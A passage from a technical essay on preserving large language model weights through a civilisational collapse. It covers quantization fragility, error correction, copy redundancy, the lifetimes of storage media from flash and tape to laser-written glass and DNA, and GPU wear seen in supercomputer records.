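The compression method can matter even more. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many weights one flipped bit changes in one weight table of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without compression, it changed one weight. Under two compression schemes it changed 70 and 8 weights, and in simulations of two others it changed 7.3 million and 16.8 million, the last of which is nearly the whole table. A plain format is therefore safer for long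 storage, even if it takes up more space.

Survivors could repair some of the damage without a clean copy. RangeGuard stores a few extra bits that record roughly how large each value should be, and replaces any value outside its range with a typical one. With this protection, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept working with one wrong bit in a million. Without such a record, survivors could try the cruder method of finding absurdly large weights and setting them to zero.

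Damage that leaves the model fluent may be more dangerous than damage that produces nonsense, because people might follow the model's bad advice. An archivist could help people detect such damage by saving a set of prompts with the model's exact answers. Huang and colleagues made their models choose the highest-scoring word every time, so an undamaged model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A different kind of chip may round numbers slightly differently, so a small mismatch after a move to new hardware wouldn't prove that the weights were damaged.

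### Error correction

It is better to restore the bits exactly. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that advanced AI could let institutions preserve their goals for millions of years or more, and discusses how to restore data exactly over very long periods. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about 3e². With e at 1 in 1,000, that is 3 in a million. Kimi K3's file has about 12.5 trillion bits, so about 37 million would still be wrong. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, and nine copies would leave only one or two wrong bits in the file.

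Error-correcting codes do this with much less space. They add redundant data that depends on many of the original bits at once, which lets a decoder find and correct errors. The noisy channel theorem, from information theory, shows that a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of any remaining error as small as one likes, if the file is long enough. If 1 bit in 1,000 is wrong at random, the theoretical minimum is about 1.2% extra storage, though practical codes need somewhat more.

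Disks already use such codes internally, so an old disk is more likely to have unreadable blocks than undetected wrong bits. Survivors can replace those blocks from another copy. If the archive includes a checksum for each block, a short number calculated from the block's contents, they can tell which version of a block is correct. Two badly damaged disks may then yield one perfect file, if no block is bad on both.

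Codes can also protect against losing whole disks. Suppose an archivist splits the weights into ten parts and calculates four more, so that any ten of the 14 are enough to rebuild the file. If each part is on its own disk and each disk has a 10% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing the file within a year is about 0.9%. Two full copies give about the same protection, 1%, but take up 43% more space. After ten years without maintenance, the chance that at least ten of the 14 disks still work is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least one of the two full copies works is 58%. Full copies are the better choice for an archive that people might abandon, especially since each one is useful on its own to whoever finds it.

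Redundancy can protect calculations too. Finnveden and colleagues describe splitting a computation into steps, running each step on several machines and passing the most common result to the next step. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Survivors with ageing accelerators could use this method for important questions, though they would get fewer answers.

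### Losing whole copies

A commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that the short life of any one device matters less than it seems, because data can be copied from device to device indefinitely. This works well if someone keeps copying it. Suppose there are six copies of the weights, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost in any year. The chance of losing all six in the same year is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If people replace the lost copies at the end of every year, the yearly risk stays at one in a million, which adds up to about 3 in 100,000 over 30 years.

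Now suppose nobody replaces them. Each copy has a 0.9^30 chance of lasting 30 years, which is 4.2%. The chance that all six are gone by then is (1 − 0.042)^6, or about 77%. The odds pass 50% after about 21 years. How often people check the copies makes an enormous difference:

| Lost copies replaced | Chance of losing all six within 30 years |
|---|---|
| Every year | 0.003% |
| Every 2 years | 0.07% |
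| Every 5 years | 2.8% |
| Every 10 years | 21% |
| Never | 77% |

Making more copies at the start is a poor substitute for maintaining them. It would take 107 unattended copies to bring the risk of losing them all within 30 years below 1%. A very large number of copies would last longer. If an open-weight model had 10,000 unattended copies, about 424 would remain after 30 years and 18 after 60, and the chance that any remained after a century would be about 23%. These figures assume that 10% of copies are lost each year, which is only an illustration, since real media fail at different rates and wear out with age.

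### When copies fail together

All of these calculations assume that losing one copy doesn't make losing another more likely. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event destroys all six copies. With yearly replacement, the risk over 30 years still rises from 0.003% to 26%. Adding a seventh copy exposed to the same event doesn't help. Even a shared risk of 0.1% a year produces a 30-year risk of 3%, about a thousand times the figure for independent losses.

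Finnveden and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. No error-correcting code can save data within a computer that a meteor hits, so they recommend storing copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost or damaged. Destroying all of them would then take a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action. This argument is strong for an institution in normal times but weaker after a collapse, because a worldwide catastrophe has already happened. A single war could destroy some copies, cut the power to others and kill the people who would have replaced them.

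Copies stored far apart can still fail together. Six drives from one production batch may share a defect. Six encrypted copies on six continents are all useless if the only key is lost. A movement that wants to destroy AI could search for every copy it knows about. Copying can also spread corruption if someone overwrites a good file with a damaged one, so people should verify the checksums before copying and keep the old disk until the new one has passed the same check.

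An archivist could make the six copies less likely to fail together by storing them on different kinds of media, in several countries, with groups that don't rely on each other. Each group would need its own key, software and printed instructions. At least one copy should be somewhere farming is likely to continue through a nuclear winter, with a computer that can read it.

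## How long storage media keep data without power

The calculations above gave every copy the same 10% chance of loss each year, but real media differ. A worn-out flash drive in a hot room can lose data within weeks, while marks inside a glass plate might last for more than 10,000 years. Most of the longest-lasting media are not on sale. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) lists the mass storage that organisations could buy in March 2026: hard drives, flash drives and two families of magnetic tape.

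### Flash drives

Solid-state drives (SSDs), USB sticks and memory cards all use flash memory, which stores data as electrons trapped in cells behind a thin layer of insulation. The amount of charge in a cell sets the voltage at which its transistor switches on. Without power, charge slowly leaks, and these voltages drift and spread until the drive misreads one voltage level as the next, as the manufacturer KIOXIA describes in *Understanding NAND Flash Memory Data Retention* (2024). Cells that hold more bits leave less room for drift because they need more levels, with two for one bit, eight for three bits and 16 for four. Heat speeds up the leak. So does wear, because every erase and rewrite slightly damages the insulation.

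JEDEC, which sets standards for flash drives, requires a consumer drive to keep its data without power for one year at 30 °C, and a server drive for three months at 40 °C. These figures apply only to a drive that has used up its rated endurance, which is the total amount of writing the maker allows for. For example, a drive rated for 100 TB of writes must still meet the requirement after all 100 TB have been written (Vättö, 2015, *The Truth About SSD Data Retention*).

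Vättö puts the retention of new SSDs at typically over ten years, but he was writing about drives with two bits per cell, and most large drives now store three or four. In 2015, many websites reported that unplugged SSDs could lose data within days. According to SNIA's *SSD data retention issue debunked*, they had misread slides that the chair of JEDEC's SSD committee prepared five years earlier. The slides gave a retention of one week for a worn-out drive that had run at 25 to 30 °C and then sat at 55 °C. Running a drive cool shortens its retention, because writing to a warm cell does less damage.

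Storing model weights causes little wear on flash, since a server writes them once and then only reads them. But the same drive may also have spent years recording logs and temporary files, so survivors should check its wear counter before relying on it.

There have been few long tests of unpowered drives, and all were small. *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues*, a Tom's Hardware article, describes a hobbyist's test of cheap SSDs that store three bits per cell. Each was left unplugged for two years with 100 GB of files on it. A nearly new drive kept every file. Another, which had been written with 280 TB despite a rating of 60 TB, had four corrupt files and took 43 minutes to check instead of 10. Four corrupt files would be easy to replace from a second copy. But a reader of the article described a lightly used drive from a good brand, storing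 two bits per cell, that had corrupt files and could not start its laptop after three and a half years on a shelf.

USB sticks give equally mixed results. Zachary Vance filled ten identical Kingston sticks with random data in 2020 and has been reading them on a 27-year schedule. *Unpowered SSD data retention test shows promising results after six years* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the stick he first read in 2026 had no errors. It also mentions another test, in which three heavily discounted sticks from two other brands all had corrupt data after one year. A lightly used drive from a good maker will probably keep nearly all of its data for several years at room temperature, but it is not reliable for a decade.

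Flash keeps data much longer if someone can power it for a few hours a year. Reading the whole drive and writing the data back restores the charge in every cell, and uses only one of the hundreds or thousands of rewrites the cells can take. Just plugging the drive in may not be enough, since not all drives refresh old data by themselves.

### Estimating a lifetime by heating

Nobody can wait ten years to find out whether a new drive lasts ten years, so engineers heat it. Heat speeds up most of the processes that destroy data, and the Arrhenius equation estimates by how much. If a given amount of damage takes time t₁ at temperature T₁, and t₂ at a higher temperature T₂, then

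t₁ / t₂ = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature.

*STAR* (2025), a paper on making SSDs last longer, used this method on 160 flash chips, baking them at 85 °C for 13 hours to simulate a year at 30 °C. *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018) gives 1.1 eV as the usual activation energy for older, flat flash chips. With that value, E/k is about 12,770. Multiplying this by the difference between 1/303 and 1/358, which is 0.000507, gives 6.47. Since exp(6.47) is about 650, 13 hours of baking is equivalent to about 8,400 hours at 30 °C, or 350 days.

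The same equation shows how much storage temperature matters. For a drive that only just keeps its data for a year at 30 °C:

| Storage temperature | Expected retention |
|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 years |
| 20 °C | 4 years |
| 30 °C | 1 year |
| 40 °C | 3 months |
| 55 °C | 2 weeks |

The requirement for server drives, three months at 40 °C, is therefore about as strict as the one for consumer drives. Judging by the table, a cheap precaution would be to keep flash drives in a cold cellar, in a sealed bag with a drying agent.

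These figures are less reliable for modern flash, which stacks its cells in many layers. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) tested such chips for up to 24 days at room temperature. They lost charge faster than flat chips, starting within seconds of being written, partly because their insulation is thinner. *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* had to fit a new activation energy for stacked flash, and noted that the value shifts with temperature and wear. Small changes in this value greatly change the estimated retention time, which depends on it exponentially. If it were 0.8 eV instead of 1.1 eV, the 13-hour bake would represent only two months of storage.

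Xue (2026) goes further in *Unlocking the Full Potential of 3D NAND Flash*, reporting that baking underestimates the real long-term errors of stacked flash by a factor of more than ten. The equation assumes that the same process causes the damage at every temperature. If charge escapes by several routes, and heat speeds up each by a different amount, a hot test mostly measures a route that may hardly matter at normal storage temperatures. Dry-oven tests also don't measure failures caused by damp, mould, drops or seized motors.

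### Hard disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains on a spinning platter. Heat can flip the grains, but makers choose materials in which this is rare, and the magnetic pattern usually outlasts the machinery around it. While a disk sits on a shelf, the lubricant in its motor bearing can thicken, its heads can stick, and damp can corrode its circuit board. Most of the largest disks contain helium, which can leak out. Makers don't generally promise how long an unpowered disk will last.

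The best evidence on old disks comes from Iron Mountain, a company that stores recordings and data for its clients. About one-fifth of the thousands of 1990s hard disks that clients ask it to work on are unreadable, according to Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024). That averages a little under 1% a year over 25 years, though more of the failures probably came late, as parts wore out. Losses would be higher for today's disks in an abandoned building, because the Iron Mountain disks had a simpler design, sat in a managed vault, and had experts trying to read them.

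Disks that were bought and stored together can also fail together. Robert Koszela of Iron Mountain describes opening a spotless case that held a music session on one disk and its backup on another, and finding that neither disk worked.

A modern hard disk holds 20 to 30 TB or more and contains its own reader, so survivors need only an ordinary computer with the right connector. If the motor fails, however, the disk can't be read even when its platters are intact. Swapping parts between disks of the same model sometimes works, but it takes a clean workspace and considerable skill.

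### Magnetic tape

Tape stores data in magnetic particles that a plastic binder holds onto a thin film. In damp air, water slowly breaks down the binder, which can turn sticky and shed particles. The film can also stretch or shrink, which matters because neighbouring tracks on the newest tapes are less than a micrometre apart. The particles are less of a worry, since Fujifilm's latest cartridge uses barium ferrite and strontium ferrite, which are already oxides and so do not rust.

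The usual tape format is LTO (Linear Tape-Open). HPE, which sells LTO cartridges, says they last up to 30 years in the recommended conditions, roughly room temperature and fairly dry air. Converge Digest's *Fujifilm introduces 100TB compressed tape cartridge* puts the life of Fujifilm's 40 TB cartridge at over 30 years, also in good conditions. The cartridge's base film is aramid, a strong plastic that tolerates a wider range of temperature and humidity. One cartridge would hold 25 copies of Kimi K3's weights.

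Unlike a hard disk, a tape cartridge has no motor or electronics to fail, and one working drive can read thousands of cartridges, provided it supports their format. MagStor's *LTO-10 has been shipping since January* (2026) reports that the newest drives, LTO-10, can't read any older tape, because the new format packs in about 65% more tracks. Tape drives are also scarce outside data centres and archives. The storage engineer David Rosenthal notes in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026) that the LTO tape shipped in 2021 held only 4% as many bytes as the hard disks shipped that year. An archivist who chooses tape should therefore store at least two drives with it, along with their interface cards and software.

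### Optical discs and film

Ordinary recordable CDs and DVDs hold data as marks in a dye, which light and heat gradually fade. Moisture can also get in at the edges and corrode the reflective layer. Even so, a yearly check of 45 home-recorded CDs and DVDs found every file intact in 2024, when the oldest discs were probably about 20 years old. Archival discs such as M-DISC replace the dye with a mineral-like layer, and their makers claim lifetimes of up to 1,000 years based on heating tests. The clear plastic around the layer may well fail before the layer does.

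The largest archival discs hold 100 GB, so Kimi K3's weights would need 16 discs. Survivors could write these with an ordinary computer and a Blu-ray writer that supports the format. They would need to keep several drives, because the lasers and small motors wear out.

Photographic film can hold digital data as a pattern of black and white dots. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 TB of public source code on 186 reels and stored them in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Svalbard. Each reel holds about 113 GB, so Kimi K3's weights would fill 14 reels. The film has a very stable polyester base and a silver image in gelatin. Air pollution can tarnish the silver, and mould eats damp gelatin, but in a cold, dry place the film should last for centuries. Anyone with a magnifying glass can see that a frame contains something, and reading it takes only a camera, a lamp and a decoding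 program. Writing the film takes special equipment that few organisations own.

### Project Silica

Microsoft Research ran Project Silica from 2017 to 2025 and published its main results in *Nature* in February 2026. The system uses a femtosecond laser, whose pulses last less than a trillionth of a second, to write data inside a glass plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick. The light normally passes through glass, but at the beam's focus it is so intense that the glass absorbs several photons at once, permanently changing a spot less than a micrometre wide. The team calls each spot a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The laser writes hundreds of layers by focusing at different depths.

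Pure fused silica has the highest capacity. Each voxel in it is a tiny elongated void that affects light differently depending on the light's polarisation, the direction in which it vibrates. The polarisation of the laser pulse sets the void's direction. The system uses eight directions, which in principle gives three bits per voxel, or about 2.56 after error correction. Forming a void used to take many pulses. The team found that two were enough, one to make a seed void and another to stretch it, and that the polarisation of the first did not matter. It then split each pulse so that one part stretched an existing seed while the other made the next. The laser therefore completes one voxel per pulse, or 10 million a second.

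A plate with 301 layers holds 4.84 TB. It measures 12 cm along each side, so its area is 144 square centimetres. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) incorrectly calls it "12-square-centimetre".

A simpler version uses borosilicate glass, the material of oven doors and kitchen dishes. One pulse makes each mark, and the pulse's energy sets how much that spot slows light, at one of four levels. A plate with 258 layers holds 2.02 TB. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*, the reading device needs one camera instead of three or four. But neighbouring marks blur together far more, and the system relies on a machine-learning model to tell them apart. Survivors would need that model, or enough known data to train another, to read any files.

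Writing is slow. A single beam in fused silica writes 25.6 megabits (3.2 megabytes) a second. At that speed, one terabyte takes 3.6 days, Kimi K3's weights take nearly six days, and a full plate takes two and a half weeks. In borosilicate, one beam writes 18.4 megabits a second and four beams together write 65.9, enough to store Kimi K3's weights in just over two days. *Microsoft's Project Silica* credits the team with writing hundreds of megabytes a second, but the published speeds are far lower. A few days is acceptable for an archive that people write only once. Reading would be faster. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, says that a reader needs to reach only about 45 megabytes a second, and at that speed it would read Kimi K3's weights in under ten hours.

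### Where "over 10,000 years" comes from

To estimate how long the marks last, the team heated written borosilicate glass to between 440 and 500 °C and measured how the marks scattered visible light as they faded. Extrapolating to lower temperatures with the Arrhenius equation gave a lifetime of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and even longer at room temperature.

Rosenthal points out that the estimate extrapolates a very long way, from a laboratory test to millennia. Even if the estimate at 290 °C were a hundred times too high, though, the marks would probably still last for many thousands of years in a cool cellar. A bigger limitation is that the estimate covers only fading through heat. In *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (Dumé, 2026), project leader Richard Black acknowledges that it leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. A plate could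 crack when a roof collapses, or its surface could cloud after centuries in wet soil. Fire is another danger, because the marks fade measurably at 440 to 500 °C and a burning building can get hotter than that. A buried metal box would probably protect the plates better than a shelf in a data centre.

Nobody can buy the system. Black describes the path to a product as "gated only by the laser", which is still too expensive. Rosenthal admires the technology but expects it to fail commercially, because the archive market is too small to bring down the price of the lasers and large customers already have tape. Microsoft made demonstration plates, including one that holds the film *Superman*, so a developer with enough money could perhaps commission a few plates to hold a model's weights.

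A British company, SPhotonix, is developing a similar glass. The company claims that a disc can hold up to 360 TB and last billions of years even at about 190 °C, according to *Data Can Be Stored for Billions of Years in This 5D Crystal*. Its prototypes write about 4 megabytes a second, so filling a 360 TB disc would take almost three years. HotHardware's *SPhotonix Touts 5D Glass Storage To Preserve Data For Billions Of Years* gives early cost estimates of $30,000 for a writer and $6,000 for a reader. If the company reaches those prices, storing several readers with an archive would be affordable.

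### Glass that an ordinary microscope can read

Simpler equipment can read a plate with a simpler pattern. In *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) engraved tiny QR codes on the surface of fused silica. They split the data into numbered blocks and turned each block into a code with built-in error correction. A laser drew the codes in a light-sensitive coating, and a reactive gas then etched the pattern about 0.6 micrometres deep into the glass.

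The researchers read the codes by photographing them through a conventional microscope. Many images showed only the outlines of the squares, so a program filled in the shapes, starting from the outermost outline and alternating black and white. A standard QR decoder then read the filled-in images. All 200 codes in the reading test decoded correctly, but the test included only codes that had been written properly. At the size the researchers preferred, about 5.5% of codes had missing or loose pieces after writing.

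They also heated samples to between 800 and 1,000 °C and extrapolated their lifetime at lower temperatures. The best estimate was 92,000 years at 189 °C and 74 billion years at 25 °C, with an activation energy of 0.983 eV. The uncertainty grows quickly further from the test temperatures. The top of the 95% range is about 100 times the bottom at 189 °C and about 8,000 times at 25 °C. Li and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as the actual life of an archive. Their codes sit on the surface, exposed to scratches, dirt and chemicals, while Silica's marks are enclosed in glass.

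The method stores far too little data per plate to be practical for model weights. A plate 12.7 cm square is projected to hold at most 2.85 GB, assuming squares half a micrometre wide and no faulty codes. The weights of Kimi K3 would need about 550 plates. Each code holds 106 bytes and took 21 seconds to draw in the tests, so at that speed one machine would need almost 18 years to fill a plate.

It is much better suited to instructions. A 300-page book takes up about a megabyte, or some 9,400 codes. One machine could draw them in 55 hours, and with the smallest squares they would cover a patch of glass 2.4 mm across. Someone who photographed one code every ten seconds could read the book in about 26 hours. They would still need a computer and a QR decoder, but the rules for QR codes are public and short enough to engrave beside the patch in letters a person can read.

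### Ceramic, metal and DNA

The company Cerabyte coats glass with a very thin layer of dark ceramic and punches holes in it with a laser. The coating resists heat and most chemicals, so data would most likely be lost through the sheet breaking or the surface wearing. The marks are visible, as with the QR codes. The programme for the October 2026 conference of IASA, the international association of sound and audiovisual archives, lists a demonstration in which people would read a feature film from Cerabyte sheets with an industrial microscope and a makeshift decoder from the physics laboratory CERN. Survivors would have to do something similar. Cerabyte's co-founder Martin Kunze also runs Memory of Mankind, an archive of ceramic tiles carrying ordinary text and pictures that people can read without a decoder.

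Etched metal can also store text. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc about 7.5 cm across, holds around 13,000 microscopic pages about the world's languages. The pages are pictures of text, so a reader needs only a good microscope. Nickel corrodes slowly in clean, dry air, so the disc could well last for thousands of years. A disc like this has plenty of space for a repair manual, but a model's weights would fill many thousands of them.

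DNA is by far the densest storage medium. A laboratory turns the data into sequences of DNA's four chemical letters and builds short strands to match. In 2026 the Library of Congress prepared a one-gigabyte vial of DNA for a time capsule to be opened after 250 years, according to Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device* (2026). Water does the most damage, because it slowly breaks the strands. In moa bones from New Zealand, at about 13 °C, half of the DNA fragments of one fairly short length break every 520 years or so. Dry DNA in a sealed metal or glass container should last much longer, and each vial holds many copies of every strand. But DNA is about the worst choice for survivors, because reading it takes a sequencing machine and fresh chemicals, most of which expire within a year or so.

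### A plate may outlast its reader

A storage medium that lasts 10,000 years is useless if no one can read it after 50. Tape, glass and DNA need a separate machine to read them, and that machine nearly always fails before the medium does. This is rarely a problem for flash and hard disks, because their reading hardware is built into the same device and wears out along with the storage medium.

The machines that read storage media age even when stored carefully. Hard disks, tape drives and computers keep their start-up software in small flash chips, which makers often rate for 10 to 20 years. These chips hold data as electric charge, and when the charge leaks away, the machine may not start, even if no moving part has worn out. An archivist could copy this software to another medium and rewrite the chips every few years, but only if the manufacturer allows it. A lost power adapter can also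 make an old disk harder to read, according to Mix.

One solution is to store data as marks that survivors can see with equipment they are likely to find. Schools and hospitals have ordinary microscopes, and biology laboratories often have phase-contrast microscopes, which show differences in how much glass slows light. Silica's readers use the same principle for borosilicate plates. Someone might be able to convert a laboratory microscope to read them, but it would have to focus on each of 258 layers and move the plate very precisely, so the conversion would take a good engineer and plenty of time.

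The archive can also include directions for building a reader. DOTS, a metal-alloy tape from Group 47, begins with a strip of readable text that explains how the data is laid out and how to make a machine to read it. The Library of Congress' *Designing Storage Architectures for Digital Collections* (2026) meeting included a talk on DOTS and one by Cerabyte on working towards an international standard for open long-term storage. A published standard would help because copies of it would survive in many places, whereas the details of a proprietary format might disappear with the company that owns it.

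A sensible archive would therefore be readable in steps. The outermost layer would be plain text in several languages, with drawings, on paper, ceramic or metal, explaining how to read a glass plate of QR codes with a microscope. Those codes would contain the full manual, the decoding software and the design of the main reader, the device that would recover the weights. If the AI is still running, it can write all of this and test it on people who have never seen the equipment.

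### Which media to use, and when

The lifetimes below assume no power and no maintenance. Those for film, glass, metal and DNA are estimates, because nobody has kept digital archives on these media for nearly that long.

| Medium | Likely life | Capacity | What survivors need to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn flash drive | Months to a year in warm rooms | 1 to over 100 TB | A computer |
| Lightly used flash drive | Probably several years | 1 to over 100 TB | A computer |
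| Hard disk | 10 to 30 years, with some losses | 20 to 30 TB | A computer |
| LTO tape | Up to 30 years if cool and dry | 30 to 40 TB (LTO-10) | A drive of the right generation |
| Archival optical disc | Decades, perhaps centuries | 100 GB | A Blu-ray drive |
| Film | Centuries if cold and dry | About 113 GB a reel | A camera, a lamp and software |
| Silica glass | Over 10,000 years, barring breakage and corrosion | 2 or 4.8 TB | A special microscope and a trained decoder |
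| QR codes in silica | Very long, but surface wear untested | Up to 2.85 GB | An ordinary microscope and software |
| Etched nickel | Probably thousands of years | About 13,000 pages | A microscope |
| DNA | Centuries or more if dry | 1 GB in a recent vial | A sequencer and fresh chemicals |

The urgent job in the first year is to copy the weights off server SSDs, where a running model's weights are most likely to be stored. If the power has already failed, a heavily worn SSD in a hot building might keep its data for only a few months. Hard disks are the obvious choice for the copy because they are common, and one disk can hold the weights and be filled in a couple of hours. This step of Davidson's plan looks easy for anyone with a working computer.

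Over the next two or three decades, survivors would do best to mix media. They could check the hard disks and rewrite some flash drives every year, and put further copies on tape if they have matching drives. Archival discs are worth the trouble of writing 16 at a time, because they share few weaknesses with magnetic media.

However, copying can't continue indefinitely on old stock. Rewriting restores the charge in a flash cell, but it doesn't repair a hard disk's bearings or a tape's binder. Blank tapes age much as full ones do, and 30 years after the factories close, even unused hard disks will be at least 30 years old. Blank archival discs might allow copying to continue for 50 years or more if their drives keep working.

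To keep weights for centuries, somebody should ideally copy them to a durable medium before the collapse. Film is the only medium in the table that a developer could pay for today, store in a cold vault and reasonably expect strangers to read in 300 years. Glass would be even better if the femtosecond laser needed to write it became cheap or a company took on special orders. Survivors with neither film nor glass copies might try to build a glass writer with a femtosecond laser from a physics laboratory or eye clinic. They would need a skilled engineer or the AI's help, and they would have to do it while those lasers still worked.

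## How long existing chips and servers keep working

An AI can't run without working accelerators, even if its weights survive intact. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that a GPU lasts about five to seven years in a blog post arguing that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. Others in the debate expect GPUs to last for decades, especially if an owner who can't buy more keeps them clean and cool. Davidson's plan depends on how long GPUs last, because it relies on existing machines for the first couple of decades.

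### How a server wears out

A typical AI server holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies, and fans or pumps. These parts age differently.

Electrons flowing through the metal wires inside a chip gradually push atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration. A wire can thin until it breaks, or the displaced metal can pile up and touch the next wire. The wires that supply power are damaged most, because their current always flows the same way. The current in signal wires keeps reversing, which pushes many of the atoms back.

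Transistors also age, because the voltage that switches them on traps charge in their insulation, which makes them switch more slowly over the years. The chip eventually makes mistakes at its original speed, but it may still work at a lower one. Some of the trapped charge escapes when the power is off, but if the insulation breaks down completely, the damage is permanent.

The most powerful accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor in the same package. Replacing a bad stack requires specialised factory equipment, but the accelerator can often work around the damage. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 848 NVIDIA A40 and A100 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer. These GPUs can swap up to 512 faulty rows of memory for spare ones, and the A100 can also stop using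 a bad address without a restart. Such measures kept the GPU running after about 71% of serious memory errors, though only 32 such errors occurred.

When a server warms up, its chips and circuit boards expand by different amounts, which strains the solder between them. Repeated heating and cooling eventually cracks the solder. As a rough rule, halving the temperature swing lets a solder joint survive about four times as many cycles. A server that runs steadily all year may therefore strain its solder less than a solar-powered one that starts up every morning.

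Most power supplies contain aluminium electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the current and hold a liquid that slowly dries out. Their life roughly doubles for every 10 °C drop in temperature. A capacitor rated for 5,000 hours at 105 °C should last about nine years at 65 °C. The same rule gives 36 years at 45 °C, but the rubber seal may well fail before then.

| Part | Usual failure | What survivors could do |
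|---|---|---|
| Chip wires and transistors | Slow down, then break or short | Lower the speed, then replace the accelerator |
| Stacked memory | Cells or connections fail | Use spare rows and avoid bad areas |
| Solder joints | Crack | Re-solder, with skill and the right equipment |
| Capacitors | Dry out | Solder in a similar one |
| Fans and pumps | Bearings wear, seals leak | Fit almost any replacement with enough flow |
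| Power supplies | Capacitors, fans or switches fail | Swap in another with the same voltages |
| Connectors | Corrode or work loose | Clean and refit them |

A failed cooling part can stop a server quickly, but these parts don't seem to fail often. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, describes eight years of running Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 288 racks of computing equipment. Each rack had one large blower, and when a blower failed, the rack overheated and shut down almost immediately. Only ten blowers failed in eight years. The pumps caused more trouble because their gaskets decayed and let refrigerant leak out. Staff eventually replaced every gasket to prevent more failures.

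Capacitors dry out and solder cracks, as MacAskill's essay mentions, but a competent technician can fix many of these faults with common parts. A dead accelerator chip or memory stack is much harder to replace, because no repair shop can make another.

### Faults that a restart cures

Many failures in operators' records are temporary. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from second-hand parts, including 128 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, and ran it for a year. The V100 went on sale in 2018, and the team paid about $200 for each one in 2024. Resetting the connection to a GPU or restarting the software ended 50 of the 58 incidents that affected service. The other eight needed new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

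Cao and colleagues divide the eight failures by 128 GPUs and report an annual device failure rate of about 6.25%. Counting only GPU failures gives 0.8%, which is more useful for estimating how long accelerators last. That figure rests on a single failed GPU, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The team had also stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the unsuitable ones. About one in six of the cluster's 32 ordinary processors failed within the year, a much higher rate, but survivors of a collapse should find replacements for those fairly easily.

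Engineers on the Blue Waters supercomputer at first replaced any processor that seemed to fail, but most of the removed processors worked when tested, so from 2017 they too tried restarting first. Only 140 of the 1,525 processor faults over the machine's life were due to dead processors, but nearly a third of its GPU faults required a new GPU.

Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 GPU errors over 855 days on the Delta supercomputer, but a single GPU produced about 99% of the 38,905 errors in the largest category. Another 2,136 errors came from a small helper processor on the GPU, and these usually required someone to restart the whole server. Thirty-one times, a server could no longer reach a GPU, which often means a loose connection or a contact damaged by heating and cooling. A survivor who finds a server that seems dead should therefore restart it, clean its connectors and refit its cards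 before stripping it for parts.

### Titan and Blue Waters

The most detailed records of GPUs wearing out come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs from 2012 to 2019. In the first years, about one GPU failed each week, which was better than its operators expected. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that GPU failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. The annual failure rate had risen from about 0.3 per 100 GPUs to about 23.

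Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the GPU failures to a resistor on the circuit board, whose silver had corroded into silver sulfide. The chips themselves were fine, but technicians couldn't easily repair the board, so they had to replace the whole GPU module, which NVIDIA no longer made. By July 2017 the laboratory had found or ordered enough modules to replace 9,500 GPUs. NVIDIA's model for choosing which GPUs to replace used their age, position and heat, and predicted over 90% of failures at their peak.

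*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016 in Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer. Of these, 4,220, or 22%, failed with uncorrectable memory errors or lost connections. Lost connections were most common at around three and a half years. Memory failures peaked near the same age and again at a different age, which suggests two separate causes. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, but they had run for less than four years when Titan closed.

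Heat greatly affected how long the GPUs lasted. Cool air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose, so GPUs near the top failed sooner. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the laboratory's study of over 100,000 GPU-years, found that failures correlated closely with the details of the cooling and the way staff assigned work. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke looked at the study's results for the coolest third of each cabinet, where over 95% of GPUs survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions and above 60% in the highest.

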